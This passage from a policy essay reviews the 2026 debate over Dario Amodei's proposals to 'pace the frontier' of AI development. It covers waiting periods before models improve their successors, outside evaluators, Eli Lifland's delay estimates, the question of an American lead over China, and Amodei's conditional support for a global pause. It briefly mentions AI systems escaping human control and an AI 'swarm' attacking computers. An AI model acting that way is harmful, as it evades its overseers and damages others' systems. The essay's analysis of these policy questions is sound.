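Sam Altman replied on the day the September essay appeared. In a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier, said this had been one of the main subjects of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, and promised to give independent evaluators the same employee-like access. "Dario and Sam don't agree on very much," Reece commented. Elon Musk also responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

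Altman endorsed slowing down in general, but he committed OpenAI only to accepting outside evaluators. This is the least demanding part of the plan for a company, because a laboratory can accept evaluators and still work as fast as it likes, though their presence does make later promises easier to check.

By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had issued an Accord on Super Intelligence that, by Amodei's account, advocated similar steps for the whole industry. Amodei now wanted a law, and his second essay sets out five principles for it. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, submit the models to outside testing, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of AI self-improvement and control the pace of frontier development more generally.

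The government would be able to block a company from training or using a dangerous model internally, as well as from selling it. This would close the gap that Alex Amadori pointed out in Amodei's June proposal, which covered only releases.

To limit self-improvement, Amodei suggests making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a much more capable model before using it to improve the next generation. An expert agency could extend the wait. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed a pretraining run by six weeks but continued its other research.

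In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, and used its model of how quickly AI could take over AI research. The estimates for waiting periods assume that every incremental improvement triggers one. The table compares the estimated time gained with two possible American leads over China.

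| Measure | Estimated delay (median) | Share of a nine-month lead | Share of a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 22% | 67% |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | 5% | 15% |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | About 1% | About 3% |

The estimates for the waiting periods are of how long they would delay the full automation of AI research. The estimate for the pretraining run is of the delay to dangerous capabilities, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. All the estimates are very uncertain, but they help show how much Amodei's rule about China has mattered so far. With a nine-month lead, American companies could adopt the longest waiting period he proposes and keep most of their lead. Anthropic's own experiment would shorten it very little. The risk that China will overtake them is therefore not yet what keeps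 companies from slowing down further.

Lifland expects a 60-to-90-day wait to delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If the lead were only three months and Chinese companies kept up their pace, that delay would be longer than the entire lead. The AI Futures Project had argued in August, however, that slowing down in the US would slow China too.

The gains are also small compared with Amodei's own goal. He thought a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and two months is a sixth of a year. Lifland liked the idea of waiting periods and thought the 14-day trial was useful practice, but wanted a much longer wait.

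Anton Leicht had complained in mid-November, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht 2026), that nobody knew what pacing meant. He likes the general idea, which he compares to flattening a curve, and distinguishes it from a pause, which he thinks would leave the world to resume from a worse position. But he argued that as long as the term stays vague, opponents can misrepresent what its supporters want, and supporters can promise benefits that would never come. The waiting period partly answers this complaint, since a regulator can measure its length. It is harder to decide which models are capable enough to trigger the wait, or to tell whether a researcher has used the new model to improve its successor.

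Karpf objected to who was making the proposal. He agreed that a few unregulated companies racing for market share and investors' money was likely to produce the worst outcomes. But Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he did not think the industry should regulate itself. A leading company does have an interest in rules that slow everyone equally, and Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In his November essay, Amodei partly addresses this objection by calling for licensed testers and a government power to block models. Karpf's worry applies mainly to the period before such a law exists, when the companies decide for themselves how much to slow down.

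### Two replies from Amodei's regular critics

Zvi Mowshowitz and Lifland both welcomed the November essay as movement in the right direction. They disagreed with different parts of it.

Mowshowitz objected to the "race to the top", Amodei's term for Anthropic's strategy of adopting good safety practices so that competitors feel pressure to copy them. For example, Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says the strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that it works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

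In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz took this to mean that Anthropic races to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that it encourages others to do both. He thought the race to the top did not justify the race to superintelligence, because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and because, as Amodei concedes, a company can also set an example from second place. He was frustrated that Amodei asserts without argument that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks very small.

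Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about China, though. Amodei had responded to the argument that China makes safety rules too risky for the United States. He said that the country has other ways to restrain China, must weigh this worry against the need for safety, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz called these points "all true" and also supported the three bills on chip controls that Amodei wanted Congress to pass. He still objected to the race among American companies, but he accepted the plan to gain a lead over China and then use it for safety.

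Lifland rejected that order of events. He thinks researchers will need many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI doing much of the work, and that the American lead is far shorter than that, so no slowdown that stays within it can make the risk very small. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks American companies should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to build superintelligence regardless. They should then go as slowly as they can without losing, and do what they can to slow China.

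Lifland's fallback is close to Amodei's main plan. If China refused to negotiate, both men would have the American industry go only slightly faster than China's and use chip controls to lengthen the lead. They disagree about what to try before that, mostly because they differ on how much time alignment work needs. For someone who thinks an extra year or two would make a large difference, a lead can provide much of that time, at least if it grows. But anyone who expects the work to take many years can get that time only from an agreement, so even a poor chance of one is valuable.

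If the United States paused for three months at the start and China carried on, a nine-month lead would shrink to six, and a three-month lead would disappear. The United States would learn whether China was willing to negotiate, but if it wasn't, the United States would have less time to spend on safety.

An earlier EA Forum essay, *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety*, partly supports Lifland's wish to try. Its author is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international restraint, though not very hopeful about either. But the author warns against dismissing an extraordinary international effort, because governments have made efforts on that scale before and political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. Public attention did change quickly in the weeks around Coxon's resignation, at least in the United States.

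### What a lead consists of

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he complains that Amodei never says what it means to lead in AI. A country might have the best model on a benchmark, the best cyberdefence, the most robots, or the most factories and hospitals that use AI, and no single country has to have all of these. A new release can reverse the order on a benchmark within a month.

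Bauschard thinks Amodei treats mentioning China as if it completed the argument. He argues that a difference in AI capability matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. China would have a serious advantage, for example, if it could cripple American weapons with cyberattacks that American systems could neither detect nor repair. He doesn't consider a higher place on a leaderboard a serious advantage, because a country also needs minerals, factories, energy, engineers and trained military units to turn a model into a fleet of drones.

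How the lead is measured matters because Amodei's rule lets democracies slow down by exactly as much as they are ahead. If officials measured the lead by benchmarks, they might allow a slowdown of several months, but if they used drone production or industrial robots, they might conclude that China was already ahead and allow none. Companies that didn't want to slow down would have good reason to prefer the measure on which China looked strongest.

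Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control, then assuming when he turns to China that the same systems will obediently serve ordinary states. This is only partly fair, since Amodei does mention that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI. The criticism applies better to what he says about the United States. He fears a Chinese lead even if China keeps control of its AI, but in that passage he does not examine an American lead with the same suspicion.

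Finally, Bauschard worries about how China might respond to a wide American lead. He cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. He writes that an overwhelming lead "could look like a closing window" to China. By this reasoning, a growing lead might bring a crisis sooner, whereas Amodei hopes a lead would provide more time.

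### Beijing's reply

China's commerce ministry responded to the September essay within two days. In a statement that Stan quoted from the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, the ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan observed that the ministry had treated an executive's personal blog post as White House policy.

This is better evidence than anyone had in 2025 about how Beijing reads Amodei. His critics had suggested that Chinese officials might take his words as a statement of American intentions, and at least one ministry said publicly that it did. But the ministry may have quoted him because a well-known American who says openly that he wants to widen his country's lead is useful to officials who already want to argue that Washington is hostile. Its statement doesn't show that anyone in Beijing changed a plan because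 of the essay.

The Global Times report *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counted 12 references to China in the essay. It quoted Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology policy commentator, as calling the proposal "hostile" and "groundless". Xiang thought Amodei was contradicting himself, because he admits that pacing AI worldwide will eventually require China's cooperation but wants to restrict its chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who runs robotics research in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as a technology that decides national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

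State media chose these experts, and none of them discussed whether AI might escape control. Xiang's complaint is still serious, and Western critics had made it first. Amodei can answer that rivals often negotiate while they compete, and that a country that is falling behind has more reason to want a deal. The United States and the Soviet Union restricted each other's access to technology throughout the decades they spent negotiating over missiles. But those talks did not require the Soviet Union to accept permanent inferiority, and Amodei writes openly in his essay that the lead should grow.

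American critics made a similar charge more bluntly. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of agitating for an "AI Cold War" while denying it, and noted that he had cheerfully told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China". Shultz conceded that Amodei was better than his rivals on regulation and safety.

Meanwhile, the two governments did cooperate a little. Xi Jinping visited Washington later in September, and the White House announced a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. Amodei praised this in a footnote to his second essay. A hotline commits neither side to slowing down, but it would be useful if a swarm like OpenAI's in one country ever attacked computers in the other. The announcement also suggests that the ministry's anger at Amodei did little to obstruct diplomacy.

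### The December condition

On December 6, six days after calling a pause infeasible and undesirable, Amodei said on X that he would support a global one that included China. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026) reports that he opposed a pause by the American industry alone. He thought the chances of China joining were "very low", and added, "but we should try". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO backs global AI pause if China agrees* (2026) reports his other condition, that countries be able to verify the agreement.

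He also doubted that such a pause would last. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reported that he preferred broader measures to slow AI worldwide, including national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation. This approach would slow China down whether or not it agreed.

The post is hard to reconcile with Amodei's description of a pause as "undesirable" in November. One of his reasons then was that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which no longer applies if China pauses too. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, count against any pause. Perhaps he meant that only a pause without China, the kind he thought likely, was undesirable. Or he may think that a verified global pause would be worth the delay to new medicines. Favaro and Clark had taken roughly that position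 for Anthropic in June.

His refusal to pause unilaterally also goes further than his September rule requires. If democracies can slow down by as much as they are ahead, a country with a nine-month lead could stop for three months, as Lifland wants, and stay within the limit. Amodei may have been thinking of a pause with no fixed end, which would eventually use up any lead.

Several critics had accused Amodei of treating cooperation with China as impossible. Rob Bensinger said that Amodei asked for proof from both optimists about diplomacy and sceptics of alignment, and Ryan Greenblatt complained that he did not separate what governments should do from what they would do. Amodei separates the two clearly in the December post, where he thinks an agreement is very unlikely but that the United States should seek one. He had said something similar to ChinaTalk in February 2025. His January 2026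 essay, in which he said he could see no way to persuade authoritarian countries, therefore now looks like his most pessimistic statement on cooperation, and the critics' charge fits it much better than it fits what he said before or after.

Amodei is still much less hopeful than some of the people he argues with, such as Scott Alexander, who in June estimated about a 40 percent chance of eventually reaching a good agreement. Bensinger's point that pessimism about diplomacy can be self-fulfilling still applies, because a government that hears a leading AI executive call the chances "very low" may not try very hard.

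Amodei has said little about what the United States would offer China. He wants it to keep its export controls while it negotiates, so Beijing could not expect a deal to lift them. One EA Forum participant had proposed such a deal in 2025. The benefits of Amodei's coalition are for countries that give up AI-powered repression, which he doesn't expect China's government to do. That leaves fear of AI itself as China's main reason to join a pause, the same motive Tegmark had relied on in 2024.
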